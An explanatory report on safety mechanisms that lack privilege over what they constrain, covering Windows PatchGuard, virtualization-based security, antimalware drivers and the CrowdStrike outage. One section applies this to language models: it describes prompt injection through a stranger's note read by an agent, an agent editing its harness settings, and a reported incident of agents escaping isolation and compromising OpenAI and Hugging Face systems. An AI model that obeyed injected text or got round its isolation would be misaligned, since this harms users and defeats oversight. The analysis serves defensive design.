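# Safety mechanisms that run without privilege over what they constrain, from PatchGuard to system prompts

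## What privilege is and what an enforcement mechanism needs from it

Enforcement is unprivileged when the mechanism enforcing a rule has no more privilege than the system it constrains. Privilege is the set of operations that a piece of software may perform, as fixed by something the software cannot change. An operating system has the privilege to stop a word processor from reading another program's memory. However the word processor is written, the operating system and the processor block the attempt. A licence check inside the same word processor has no such privilege, because it is part of the program it governs and runs on a computer the customer owns.

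Many safety mechanisms, like the licence check, run without privilege over what they constrain. Microsoft guards the core of Windows with a component that runs inside that core. Game publishers put anti-cheat software on computers that the suspected cheats own. Companies that deploy language models restrict them with a few paragraphs of English, which the model reads along with the rest of its input. These mechanisms are weak in theory, but people build them anyway, often because no stronger position is available and sometimes because a weak barrier is enough.

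### Who sets the limits

A processor can run code in more than one mode. According to Microsoft's *User mode and kernel mode*, applications on a Windows computer run in user mode, while the kernel (the core of the operating system) and many drivers (the programs that operate devices) run in kernel mode. Windows gives each application a private range of memory addresses, so one application cannot alter another's data or the kernel's. By contrast, all kernel-mode code shares one address space, so a driver that writes to the wrong address can corrupt the operating system's data.

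Somebody has to set these limits, and they are useless if the application can reset them. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, builds up a solution from very simple hardware. The processor has a descriptor register that holds two numbers: the base, which is the lowest address the running program may use, and the bound, which is how far past the base it may go. With a base of 5,000 and a bound of 1,000, a program can reach address 5,400, but a circuit on the path to memory blocks a request for address 7,000. The processor also keeps a privileged state bit and accepts changes to the register only while that bit is on, which stops the program from loading new numbers. One program, the supervisor (roughly today's kernel), runs with the bit on. An ordinary program can turn the bit on only through an instruction that hands control to the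 supervisor in the same step, at an entry point fixed in advance.

The supervisor sets the application's limits and the hardware applies them, and the application can't reach either. The supervisor keeps its table of bases and bounds in its own memory, which the same hardware stops applications from accessing. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that the mechanism that protects users from one another commonly protects itself too, which sometimes confuses people. An unprivileged mechanism lacks this self-protection.

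A hypervisor is software that runs beneath an operating system and can restrict even its kernel. Arm's *Learn the Architecture*, a set of guides to a widely used family of processors, names four privilege levels, EL0 to EL3. *AArch64 Exception Handling* (2016) lists what typically runs at each: applications at EL0, the kernel at EL1, a hypervisor at EL2, and low-level firmware, which is software built into the device, at EL3. Microsoft's *Virtualization Based Security System Resource Protections* assumes that malicious code could take over the Windows kernel. As part of a feature called virtualization-based security, the Windows hypervisor therefore checks the kernel's attempts to use certain registers that control the processor's behaviour, and it blocks access to any register it does not recognise.

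Privilege is a relation between two pieces of software. The kernel has privilege over a web browser but not over the hypervisor. In its account of Windows 11's hardware protections, Microsoft describes a processor mode with higher effective privilege than even the hypervisor, and warns of malware that runs in firmware before Windows loads.

### What the Anderson report asked for

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Until then it had mostly kept outsiders away from its machines and cleared everyone inside to the same level. That protection wasn't enough on a shared computer, because an authorized user could write a program that modified the operating system and suspended its controls. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out an expert panel's response, which centered on the reference monitor,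 a component that checks every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The list amounts to a table with users and programs as rows, files and devices as columns, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

Anderson attached three requirements to any working version:

1. It must be tamper-proof.
2. It must always be invoked.
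3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

The mechanism must be tamper-proof because nobody can guarantee its integrity if anyone can alter it, through a program or by hand, as Anderson (1972) noted in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*. It must also be invoked every time. If designers exempt some programs from the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus, and they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. The mechanism itself must be small enough to examine in full, because otherwise there is no basis for certifying the system.

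Anderson applied the requirements to a real machine, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware had a bounds register much like the one described above, and it confined user programs well enough. But a user program had to call the supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran in a state that suspended the bounds check, which broke the rule of constant invocation. Treating GCOS III itself as the reference monitor would not have helped, because with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. As evidence that it could be tampered with, Anderson pointed to the number of penetration exercises that had already succeeded against it. The machine had a privileged mode and still failed all three requirements, so privilege is at best a precondition for a sound mechanism.

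Anderson was also sceptical about testing by attack. If a team of friendly attackers finds flaws and the manufacturer repairs them, others may remain, and if the team finds nothing, the system's security is still unknown. Every such team the panel knew of had found flaws. The panel thought equally little of adding security to an existing system, which is how many unprivileged mechanisms begin.

Complete mediation means that every request for a protected resource is checked before it reaches that resource. Saltzer and Schroeder extended this requirement to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when designers most easily forget it. They also said that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. The trusted computing base is everything that has to work correctly for the security policy to hold. "Trusted" means that the rest of the system depends on these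 parts, whether or not they deserve trust. Where all kernel code shares one address space and nothing beneath the kernel restrains it, every driver is in effect part of the trusted computing base, including third-party drivers.

### More privilege, equal privilege, less privilege

A mechanism with more privilege than the system it constrains may be able to meet Anderson's requirements. A kernel has more privilege than an application, and a hypervisor has more than a kernel. A mechanism with equal privilege runs in the same environment as the code it watches, as when a kernel component guards the kernel or a program contains its own licence check. A mechanism with less privilege, such as a user-mode program that looks for hostile code in the kernel, is in the worst position. It learns about the machine only through the kernel, so a corrupted kernel can make the machine appear healthy.

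A small example shows why equal privilege fails the tamper-proof requirement. Suppose a program may store at most 100 records, and a check compares the current count with 100 before each new one. The check's instructions and the limit both sit in memory that the program can write to. The program, or a person steering it, replaces the 100 with 1,000, which the hardware treats as an ordinary write to an address within bounds. The check still runs every time, and its few lines of logic are still easy to verify, but it gives the wrong answer. Adding a second check to inspect the first doesn't help, because the program can write to that check's memory too. If the designer instead moves the check and the records into the supervisor's memory, so that the program has to ask for each new record, the same logic is enough because the processor refuses the program's write to the limit.

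The check will still catch honest mistakes. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that computers with no real protection often had features of this kind, so any breach was probably deliberate, though they thought it wrong to call the result security. The check may also slow an opponent down. Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "work factor" for the effort needed to get round a mechanism, measured against the attacker's resources. Four-letter passwords allow 456,976 possibilities, which is a serious obstacle for a person at a keyboard but takes less than half a second for a computer that tries a million a second. The designer of an equal-privilege mechanism has little except the work factor to rely on, and can raise it by obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it does the same thing but is harder to understand or change. Relying on obfuscation conflicts with Saltzer and Schroeder's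 principle of open design, that a mechanism should not depend on the attacker's ignorance. They argued that nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret, which includes any system sold to the public.

### The cat-and-mouse pattern

When a defender and an opponent have comparable access, they tend to go back and forth. The defender adds a check, the opponent studies it and finds a way around it, the defender changes the check, and the opponent studies the new version. The defender could end this cycle by putting the check where the opponent cannot alter it, and the opponent could end it by gaining a means of control that no update can remove. Until one of them does, the outcome depends on who moved last and how much effort each side is willing to make, so a report that a mechanism "works" or "is broken" goes out of date quickly.

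Memory attacks and the defences against them partly follow this pattern. According to Microsoft, when operating systems began to stop programs from executing code in areas reserved for data, attackers turned to return-oriented programming, which got past that defence. Windows now keeps a separate copy of the addresses to which a program's functions should return, with support built into Intel and AMD processors. This defence responds to the attackers' new technique, but it also relies on hardware that an ordinary program does not control. Defenders without such a resource have to keep changing their defences.

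### Three kinds of opponent

Whether a mechanism has enough privilege depends on who is trying to defeat it. An outside attacker starts with no access and must first compromise a program. The attacker then has that program's privilege and may try to gain more.

The owner of a machine can install drivers, start another operating system or open the case. The reference monitor was not meant to defend against the owner, because Anderson's panel assumed that the Air Force owned the computers and locked the rooms they stood in. Anti-cheat software and copy protection mainly have to resist the owner, so they fall outside the assumptions of the classic theory. An intermediate case is an employee who has administrator rights on a laptop that the employer owns. On some Windows machines, a feature called configuration lock watches the security settings and restores them within seconds if the employee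 changes them.

The third possible opponent is the constrained system itself. An ordinary word processor doesn't interfere with its licence check, but malware is written to interfere with antivirus programs, and an AI system may do something similar without anyone having intended it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by security researchers from several universities and companies, treats prohibited actions the same way whether they result from outside manipulation, model error or a misaligned objective, and counts the model as a potential attacker of the trusted computing base. It cites an incident involving AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating internally with some of their safeguards reduced. The agents used shared infrastructure to get past their isolation, and they compromised systems at both OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face.

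### What a language model reads

A language model takes in text and produces text. The text it reads at one time is its context window, which usually opens with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, followed by the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies. The model cannot open a file or send an email itself, so ordinary software around it, the agent harness, carries out such actions. The harness passes the text to the model, carries out any action requested in the reply, adds the result to the context window and calls the model again. A model working in such a loop is called an AI agent, and the facilities it can call on, such as a file reader or a web browser, are its tools.

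Suppose a developer writes in the system prompt that the agent must not delete anything outside the project folder. A user then asks the agent to free some disk space. The harness lists the files on the disk and opens a page of notes, in which a stranger has written that the backups should be deleted. The context window now holds the developer's rule, the user's request and the stranger's sentence in sequence, with markers showing where each begins. Model developers also train their models to rank system instructions above the user's, and the user's above text that tools return. This ranking is called the instruction hierarchy. If the model still treats the stranger's sentence as an instruction, the result is called a prompt injection.

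A language model has no equivalent of the descriptor register. It processes trusted and untrusted text as a single stream of tokens (words and pieces of words), and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* rates the instruction hierarchy as probabilistic protection at best. Researchers can measure how far models obey their system prompts, but a high score would show only that they tend to obey.

Unlike code that overwrites a writable check, the stranger's sentence leaves the developer's rule unchanged in the context window. But the model reads both and decides whether the rule applies, even though the rule is meant to constrain the model. This arrangement also fails Anderson's other requirements, because no separate step checks each proposed action against the rule, and a model with billions of learned parameters is too large to test completely.

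The harness is a better place for a reference monitor. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that developers should treat the model as untrusted, as an operating system treats any program, and enforce policy where the agent's requests reach files, commands and networks. A harness that blocks deletions outside the project folder will block them no matter what the model has read, provided that every deletion passes through the harness and the agent cannot edit it. An agent with write access to the harness's settings could remove the restriction, just as the earlier program could change 100 to 1,000.

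The difficulty with this approach is writing the policy down. An Android app does a more or less fixed set of things, so its developer can choose its permissions in advance. An agent gets its task in conversation, and the task changes along the way. A harness can easily check whether a file is in a folder, but it has no comparable way to check whether a customer would mind getting a particular email, so a rule about that tends to end up as a sentence in the system prompt.

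## PatchGuard, which protects the Windows kernel from inside it

Kernel Patch Protection, better known as PatchGuard, is a component of 64-bit Windows that looks for unauthorised changes to the kernel. It runs inside the kernel, with the same privilege as the drivers it has to restrain. Microsoft introduced it in 2005. About a decade later, in Windows 10, Microsoft began to put similar checks beneath the kernel, where they have privilege over it.

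### Why Microsoft closed the kernel

Windows drivers share the kernel's memory, so a driver can rewrite the kernel. Doing so is called kernel patching, which is unrelated to the patches that fix bugs. Microsoft's developer FAQ, *Kernel patch protection*, describes a typical case. The kernel keeps a table of addresses, one for each service that programs can request, such as starting a new process. If a driver replaces an address in the table with the address of its own code, every request for that service goes to the driver first.

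Antivirus companies and malware authors both used this position. An antivirus driver could stop a malicious program from starting, and a rootkit, which is malware that conceals its presence, could hide its files from the antivirus product. Microsoft objected to both because its crash reports showed that harmless and malicious patches commonly crashed Windows. Ben Fathi, who ran the company's security technology unit, also complained that vendors' products broke whenever Microsoft changed something in the kernel, according to Mail & Guardian's *Antivirus vendors raise threats over Vista in Europe* (2006).

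Microsoft could no longer forbid kernel patching on 32-bit Windows without breaking products that people already used. The 64-bit editions were new, and few companies had written drivers for them. According to O'Reilly's *Kernel Patch Protection*, Microsoft saw a chance to keep these editions stable before a large body of third-party software was written for them. PatchGuard therefore appeared first in the 64-bit editions of Windows XP and Windows Server 2003, for the x64 processors made by AMD and Intel.

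### Periodic checks, concealment and a crash

PatchGuard periodically checks a predetermined list of kernel code and data for changes. The list includes the table of services and the tables the processor uses to find the code that handles an interrupt. If PatchGuard finds a change, it deliberately crashes the machine.

Microsoft does not publish the full list of what PatchGuard checks, and it obfuscates the checking code, which is also hard to find in memory. According to the research blog Windows Internals, Microsoft hides these details because a rootkit already running in the kernel has enough privilege to rewrite PatchGuard, and only the concealment prevents it from doing so.

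PatchGuard fits Anderson's requirements poorly. It is not tamper-proof, and it doesn't run on every change, so a machine may run for a long time with a modified kernel, and PatchGuard may never detect the change. Outsiders also have trouble verifying PatchGuard because Microsoft has disguised it. Intermittent checking also makes things harder for attackers, because someone who seems to have bypassed PatchGuard can't easily tell whether the method works or the relevant check hasn't run yet.

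Some companies asked Microsoft to let "known good" vendors keep patching the kernel. In *An Introduction to Kernel Patch Protection*, Field rejected this on behalf of the Windows kernel security team. Windows had no reliable way to tell good code from bad once both were in the kernel, and a malware author could bundle an approved product with an attack. Even an honest vendor's patch would have made the system less stable. Field added that an exemption would make it harder to later use a hypervisor to protect the kernel.

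### The dispute with antivirus companies

The argument became public in 2006, shortly before Microsoft released Windows Vista. The major antivirus companies Symantec and McAfee had built products that relied on patching the kernel, and Microsoft was starting to sell its own security software. A Symantec spokesperson called PatchGuard a good idea that shut the company out. McAfee accused Microsoft of using its control of the kernel to exclude competitors, as Virus Bulletin's *McAfee joins Vista battle* (2006) reported. The disputed functions included intrusion prevention and security products' protection against tampering.

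Both companies also argued that malware authors would bypass PatchGuard and ignore the rules, while legitimate vendors would obey them and lose the ability to respond. McAfee said that patching the kernel directly let it get fixes to customers fastest.

Other vendors had less trouble. Sophos, a British competitor, told the Guardian that it did not feel locked out. In *Microsofts Fathi Responds to Vista Security Concerns*, an interview by Hines, Fathi pointed out that Trend Micro already had an antivirus product for Vista while Vista was still in testing, and that PatchGuard had been on the market for some time before anyone complained. This evidence weakens the claim that antivirus software needed to patch the kernel, although it doesn't show that the supported interfaces could do everything Symantec's and McAfee's products had done.

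The European Commission raised the matter with Microsoft as a competition issue. On 13 October 2006, Microsoft's general counsel announced a compromise (*Brad Smith Press Conference Transcript*, 2006). Microsoft would keep PatchGuard but add application programming interfaces (APIs), documented ways for a program to request a service, so that security products could get what they needed from the kernel without changing it. McAfee was not satisfied at first. Johnston (2006), in *McAfee Claims Foul on Vista Security Code*, quoted a spokesperson who called it unacceptable to wait for a service pack that would come out after Vista.

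Microsoft drafted the interfaces that December with feedback from 26 security vendors. According to Computerwoche's *Microsoft releases first draft of PatchGuard APIs*, they covered areas such as tamper protection and program loading, and Fathi said they dealt with most of the vendors' requests. He still refused to let any vendor modify the kernel. Almost a year after the settlement, Redmond Channel Partner's *Security Changes Coming in Vista SP1* (2007) still described the interfaces as part of a forthcoming release. By then, eWeek's *McAfee Lauds Microsofts* reported, McAfee had seen early versions and was "totally pleased with the direction".

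Symantec and McAfee had also doubted that Microsoft would hold its own products to the same rules. Microsoft insisted that it would, and Windows Live OneCare, its consumer antivirus product at the time, worked without patching the kernel. Antivirus drivers still ran in kernel mode with the new interfaces, and Microsoft started moving them out only many years later.

### Workarounds and updates

Researchers began to get past PatchGuard within about a year of its release. Two of them, writing as skape and Skywing, published a paper in January 2006. On 13 June, Microsoft released an update that added checks (Microsoft, 2006). The security company Authentium had a working bypass by October. Skywing published a paper on the second version of PatchGuard in January 2007. On 14 August, Microsoft released another update and said it planned to keep issuing them periodically (Microsoft, 2007). Skywing's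 paper on the third version came out the following month.

Bypasses and updates continued long after that. The Record's *PoC published for new Microsoft PatchGuard KPP bypass* lists three bypass techniques from 2017 and 2019, and Paganini (2021), in *Experts devised a new attack to bypass Microsoft PatchGuard*, reported another in May 2021. The updates did not stop new bypasses because PatchGuard still ran inside the kernel.

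Microsoft has treated these workarounds differently from ordinary security flaws. It said that neither of the early updates involved a vulnerability, since the known methods required a system that an attacker had already compromised. According to The Hacker News (2017), Microsoft similarly told the firm behind a technique called GhostHook in 2017 that the attacker would already have to be running code in the kernel, so the report did not merit a security update, though a future version of Windows might address it.

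This position follows from the design. Microsoft publishes a list of the Windows security boundaries it intends to repair when somebody breaches them. The list includes the boundary between ordinary programs and the kernel, but not PatchGuard. Microsoft states in the same document that even the line between an administrator and the ordinary kernel is not a security boundary, because administrators can switch off security features anyway. PatchGuard is separated even less from the code it constrains, since both run inside the same kernel.

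### What PatchGuard achieved

By 2017 PatchGuard had stopped most rootkits from working effectively on 64-bit Windows, according to IBTimes UK. The article gives no figures, and PatchGuard was one of many defences that Microsoft added over those years, so it is hard to say how much of the decline it caused. Microsoft never promised that PatchGuard would stop all malware.

The effect on legitimate vendors is much clearer. An antivirus company sells a product under its own name and has to keep it working through years of Windows updates. If it relied on a workaround, the next update to PatchGuard could crash its customers' computers, and Microsoft warned developers that undocumented methods might stop working. That risk strongly deters vendors. It deters malware authors less, because an attack may need to work only for a few weeks on some of the machines it reaches.

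Symantec and McAfee were right about this asymmetry, but it damaged Microsoft's case less than they thought. Much of the instability came from legitimate products that patched the kernel, and removing those patches helped even where malware got through. It also meant that legitimate software no longer needed to modify the kernel by the time a stronger mechanism was available. Microsoft would have found it very hard to introduce a rule that hardware enforces without exceptions while the leading antivirus products were still breaking it.

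### Two trust levels

Microsoft's stronger mechanism is virtualization-based security, which arrived with Windows 10 and Windows Server 2016. Microsoft's *Virtual Secure Mode*, the specification for the underlying hypervisor features, sets out how it works:

1. Early in start-up, the hypervisor takes exclusive control of the hardware settings that determine which software can reach which memory.
2. Windows begins running in the lower of two virtual trust levels, VTL0, and asks the hypervisor to enable the higher one, VTL1. The design has room for 16 levels, of which Microsoft has implemented two.
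3. The ordinary kernel stays in VTL0 with its drivers and most applications. A separate program, the secure kernel, runs in VTL1.
4. The secure kernel tells the hypervisor which parts of VTL0's memory the software there may read, write or execute. Software in VTL0 cannot change these permissions, and no level can set its own.
5. If code in VTL0 attempts something that the permissions forbid, the hypervisor intercepts the attempt and passes control to VTL1, which decides how to respond.

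The two levels also have separate copies of important processor registers, and software in VTL0 cannot interrupt software in VTL1.

The hardware can enforce all this because it translates each memory address twice, as Microsoft's *Introducing Kernel Data Protection* explains. The kernel's tables convert the address a program uses into an intermediate address, which the hypervisor's tables convert into a location in physical memory. Both sets of tables carry permissions, and an access succeeds only if both allow it.

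Suppose a page of memory (a small fixed-size block) holds a security policy, and the hypervisor's tables mark the page read-only. A malicious driver has the privilege to edit the kernel's tables, so it makes the page writable there and tries to overwrite the policy. The processor also checks the hypervisor's tables and blocks the write. The driver can't edit those tables because only the hypervisor can reach them. The hypervisor has the same kind of control over the kernel that Saltzer and Schroeder's descriptor register gave a supervisor over an application.

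### Protecting code, data and the monitor itself

Hypervisor-protected code integrity, which Microsoft also calls memory integrity, applies these permissions to code. Windows checks that drivers and system files are properly signed before it loads them. If the ordinary kernel performs this check, an attacker who controls the kernel can interfere with it. Microsoft's *Virtualization-based Security (VBS)* describes how memory integrity moves the check into the isolated environment. A page of kernel memory becomes executable only after its contents pass the check, and an executable page is never writable. An attacker who finds a bug in the kernel therefore cannot alter existing code or run altered memory as new code. The processor blocks such a change when it is attempted, whereas PatchGuard might detect it only some time later.

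Once attackers could no longer change code so easily, they turned to data. They would load a signed but flawed driver, use the flaw to alter the data where Windows recorded its signing policy, and then install an unsigned driver. Microsoft responded in 2020 with Kernel Data Protection, which lets the kernel and its drivers place data under the same kind of read-only protection. A driver can ask to have a section of its own data protected, or request memory from a pool that the secure kernel manages and fill it once. By default, nothing in VTL0 can then modify that data. Windows uses the feature to protect its signing policy. Microsoft also recommended it to makers of anti-cheat and copy-protection drivers, who have similar trouble keeping their data intact.

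HyperGuard is PatchGuard's counterpart in VTL1. According to Windows Internals, it keeps a hash, a short numerical fingerprint, of each page it watches and recalculates the hash later to see whether the page has changed. Some of its checks run at random intervals, much as PatchGuard's do. Others run every time the ordinary kernel attempts certain sensitive operations, which the hypervisor intercepts and hands to HyperGuard. HyperGuard comes close to complete mediation of those operations.

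The clearest sign of the difference in privilege is that HyperGuard isn't hidden. Its functions have recognisable names, and a researcher easily found them and described what they do in the Windows Internals articles. This knowledge is of little use to a rootkit in the ordinary kernel, which cannot write to the memory where HyperGuard runs. HyperGuard can therefore follow Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of open design, which PatchGuard has to violate, with almost no drawback.

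### What remains exposed

Virtualization-based security moved several things out of the ordinary kernel's reach: the decision about which code may run in kernel mode, the permissions that enforce that decision, the monitor, and any data a developer chooses to lock. It can also keep data secret. Microsoft's *Virtualization-based security (VBS) memory enclaves* (2018) describes a database that decrypts sensitive records only inside a protected region, where neither malware nor the database's administrators can read them.

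But much of the kernel's data can't be made read-only, because the kernel constantly updates its records of running programs and open files. HyperGuard's page hashes can't protect this data either, because a hash is useful only for a page that should not change. An attacker inside the ordinary kernel can still misuse this data, and a driver with a valid signature can still contain a flaw. When Kernel Data Protection was introduced, it fixed the permissions on physical memory, but the secure kernel checked only periodically that the kernel's addresses still led to the protected locations.

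The arrangement also depends on Windows starting up uncompromised, because the ordinary kernel supplies HyperGuard with most of the list of things to watch while Windows is loading, and HyperGuard accepts no changes to its setup afterwards. Virtualization-based security therefore requires Secure Boot, which allows only authorised code to run before the operating system. It also needs suitable processors, firmware and drivers. Cherry (2021), in *Windows Virtualization-Based Security*, noted that Windows 11's hardware requirements allow these protections to come on automatically, while on Windows 10 whether they do depends on the machine.

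The secure kernel and the hypervisor are now part of the trusted computing base, so a fault in either could undo the protection they provide. *Analysis of Windows Secure Kernel security bugs* (Jagt, 2025) examined faults that Microsoft had already repaired in the secure kernel and found a new one, although Microsoft's hardening prevented a full compromise without further flaws. Microsoft treats such faults differently from PatchGuard workarounds. Its list of security boundaries includes the one between the two trust levels, so it says it intends to fix reported flaws that let VTL0 tamper with VTL1's private memory, if they are severe enough.

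## Antimalware software, into the kernel and out again

PatchGuard, which runs inside the Windows kernel it protects, stopped antivirus companies from patching the kernel, but their drivers still ran there. In July 2024 one of those drivers crashed about 8.5 million computers. Microsoft has since built a way for security products to do much of their work in user mode. That seems to put them back at the same privilege level as the malware they look for, though Windows now does a good deal for them.

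### Why scanners needed the kernel

A scanner that runs as an ordinary program can read files and compare them with descriptions of known malware, but it sees them only through the kernel, where a rootkit can hide its own files. Even without reaching the kernel, malware with the same rights as the scanner can try to shut it down or interfere with its memory. Most products include a user-mode service, a background program that removes malware and often downloads descriptions of new threats. Microsoft's *Protecting anti-malware services* describes this service as a frequent target, because disabling it disables the machine's protection. Vendors wrote extra code to defend the service, with mixed results, and that code had to distinguish attacks from the legitimate operations Windows performs on every service.

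Timing was another problem. When a program starts, Windows can notify a kernel driver, which can end the program before it does anything. Pavel Yosifovich, a specialist in Windows architecture, told CIO Dive that user-mode software gets the notification only afterwards, which may be too late if the program is malicious and finishes quickly.

Vendors therefore put drivers in the kernel. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains that a driver can observe the whole system, load before ordinary programs, handle heavy network traffic efficiently and help a product withstand attackers who have administrator rights. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* argued that the design of Windows made kernel access necessary for the strongest protection. CrowdStrike had an interest in this argument because it sells a product built this way, but Microsoft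 also used kernel drivers for its own security software.

### Early loading and protected processes

A security driver and a malicious driver have the same privilege, so it matters which one loads first. Windows 8 introduced early-launch antimalware drivers, which start before other companies' components. According to Microsoft's *Early Launch Antimalware*, these drivers can influence which later start-up drivers Windows initialises. Sophos's *Driving lessons* explains that the company's user-mode software adds malicious drivers it detects to a blocklist, and that the early-launch driver keeps them from loading at the next start-up. Sophos protects the blocklist against tampering, since malware could otherwise remove itself from the list.

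Windows 8.1 then let antimalware vendors run their user-mode service as a protected process, which earlier versions of Windows had used for playing copy-protected media. Windows loads only code signed by Microsoft or the vendor into the protected service. Unprotected programs cannot write to its memory or insert code into it, and even an administrator cannot stop it. The service has to stop itself when the vendor needs to update it, so Microsoft warns vendors to let only trusted callers request a stop.

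To qualify, a vendor must install an early-launch driver that lists the certificates used to sign the service. Windows reads the list at start-up and can then recognise the genuine service without relying on what the service reports about itself.

The protected service still runs in user mode and, like other programs there, cannot execute the processor's privileged instructions. However, the kernel, which has privilege over both the service and user-mode malware, blocks certain operations against the service, so the vendor's software does not have to fend them off itself. Malware that reaches the kernel has privilege over the service and the same privilege as the vendor's driver.

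### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon is an endpoint detection and response (EDR) product, which watches how programs behave on each computer and intervenes when the behaviour looks like an attack. The software on each machine, called the sensor, includes a kernel driver. CrowdStrike can respond to new attacks without changing the driver's code by sending out small files of detection rules, which the sensor interprets.

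CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a type of rule whose definition listed 21 input fields, while the sensor's code supplied only 20. The company had added this rule type in February 2024 for attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate. Nobody noticed the mismatch, partly because the first rules and CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases all had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor didn't need to read the missing value.

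On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a rule that specified something to look for in field 21. The program that validates rules before release was built on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values, so it passed the rule. On customers' machines, the sensor tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, which took it to an invalid memory address past the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

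If an application had made this mistake, the processor would have blocked the access and Windows could have closed and restarted the application. But a driver shares its memory with the kernel, and Windows cannot safely discard a faulty driver and carry on, so it halts the whole machine. Falcon's driver loads early in start-up to help against malware, but this made recovery harder because a restarted computer could load the same driver and rules and crash again. CIO Dive reported that affected machines restarted endlessly or went into recovery mode.

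Cimpanu (2026), in *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel*, puts the number of crashed PCs at 8.5 million. They belonged to airlines, banks, hospitals, emergency services and others. Fortune 500 companies alone lost more than $5 billion, according to CIO Dive. By 29 July about 99% of Falcon's Windows sensors were online again. The outage involved no attacker and came entirely from a safety mechanism that failed while running with privilege. A third-party review found that attackers couldn't have exploited the bug, according to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024).

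### How much the kernel was to blame

CrowdStrike could have prevented the outage without leaving the kernel. If the sensor had checked the length of the list before reading from it, the bad read would not have happened. A test with a real value in field 21 would have exposed the mismatch, and a staged release would have confined the damage to a small share of customers. CrowdStrike later made all these changes and gave customers more control over when new rules reach their machines.

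Tony Anscombe of ESET, a CrowdStrike competitor, told CIO Dive that the severity of the outage "would have probably been very different" had Falcon's process run in user mode. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft to Preview New Windows Endpoint Security Platform After CrowdStrike Outage* (2025) attributed the crash to an improperly tested update and the scale of its effects to the use of kernel drivers. This seems right. Better testing makes faults less likely, but a company that sends out new rules often will eventually make another mistake, and that mistake will do less harm if the code runs outside the kernel.

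Certification had a related gap. CrowdStrike submitted each release of its sensor to Microsoft's certification tests with the rule files that existed at the time, but kept sending out new rules afterwards. CrowdStrike classes these files as configuration data, not code, but they could make the driver do something it had never done in testing, as happened on 19 July. Anderson's requirement that an enforcement mechanism be completely testable is hard to meet when the mechanism's behaviour changes with every update to its rules.

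Microsoft had already addressed this kind of problem in Windows itself by moving some complicated services, such as the code that reads font files, from the kernel into user mode. It was still unclear whether a security product could make the same move without becoming easy to switch off.

### The Windows Resiliency Initiative

Microsoft met with security vendors and government officials in September 2024, and that November it launched the Windows Resiliency Initiative, a programme to make Windows fail less often and recover more easily. According to Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), vendors in the Microsoft Virus Initiative, its partnership programme for security companies, must now release updates gradually, monitor the results and test their procedures for handling incidents. The initiative also includes quick machine recovery, which lets Microsoft send repairs to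 computers that can no longer start. Many of the machines running Falcon needed such repairs in 2024.

The most ambitious part is the Windows endpoint security platform, a set of APIs that let a product in user mode monitor the system and block activity. Microsoft gave selected vendors a private preview in July 2025. David Weston, then Microsoft's vice president in charge of operating system security, called this version a minimum viable product in CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates*. Use of the platform was optional, but the new rules on updates were stricter. Weston said a vendor that failed to meet them would lose access to the platform.

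The platform became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. Microsoft's *What's next* lists eight products that will use it. Bitdefender's free antivirus and Sophos Endpoint are due by the end of 2026. CrowdStrike, ESET and Microsoft's Defender are due in the first quarter of 2027, with Defender only as a preview. SentinelOne, Trellix and TrendAI are due in the first half of that year. Cimpanu notes that these products will move only partly to the platform.

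### Privilege through a narrow interface

Antimalware vendors that move their products to user mode give up kernel privilege in return for fewer crashes, but Windows can still protect a product's process, and a driver that other user-mode programs cannot alter can supply its information. Jeff Tang, an independent Windows security consultant, objected to the move, telling CIO Dive that a user-mode product is on the same level as the malware, so each has the same opportunity to stop the other. That is true of an ordinary program, but much less true of one with these protections.

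DbgMan (2026), in *WESP*, an independent researcher's analysis of the platform's files, shows how the work is divided:

1. A Microsoft driver in the kernel watches events such as programs starting, files opening and changes to the registry, the database in which Windows keeps its settings.
2. The security product, running in user mode, writes rules about these events and passes them to the driver.
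3. The driver applies the rules. It can notify the product of an event, stop a program from starting, or block an operation on a file or the registry.
4. Before accepting rules from a program, Windows checks the program's credentials and whether it is running as a protected process.

In this arrangement, the antimalware product has no privilege of its own, but the system grants it some. A component with privilege over the malware does the enforcing, so this is not unprivileged enforcement by this report's definition.

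A driver in the kernel can read or change almost anything there, by design or by accident, whereas an antimalware product on Microsoft's new platform can only submit rules of the kinds that Microsoft's driver accepts. If the product crashes while interpreting its own detection files, Windows can restart it like any other program. Microsoft's driver still has to be free of serious faults, but it is one component that many products share. Microsoft wrote it in Rust, a programming language designed to prevent errors like Falcon's out-of-bounds read.

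Some risk remains because the product can still block things. A valid rule that stops an essential program from running could keep a computer from starting, even without a memory error. Microsoft says Windows includes recovery mechanisms for cases where a product or one of its rules causes trouble during start-up. Sharing one driver also concentrates the risk, since a flaw in it could weaken every product that relies on it.

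### Support and doubts among vendors

The vendors that worked with Microsoft have mostly praised the platform in public, often in statements that Microsoft published. Bitdefender called it an alternative foundation outside the kernel, while CrowdStrike said that it would "augment the kernel-level protection" that Falcon's customers already have, which suggests that its driver will stay. ESET supported the platform in 2025 on the condition that customers lose no security or performance.

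Yosifovich doubted that products could leave the kernel entirely without extensive re-engineering or a loss of capability. According to Elastic's *Endpoint Protection & Security*, he later examined the preview version and found that it notified a user-mode product when a program was starting but gave the product no apparent way to block it. Microsoft says that products can block events in the finished version, and the rules that DbgMan describes would let the driver do so without waiting for the product. That works when the vendor can express the decision as a rule in advance, but it may work less well for an unfamiliar program that the product has to analyse first.

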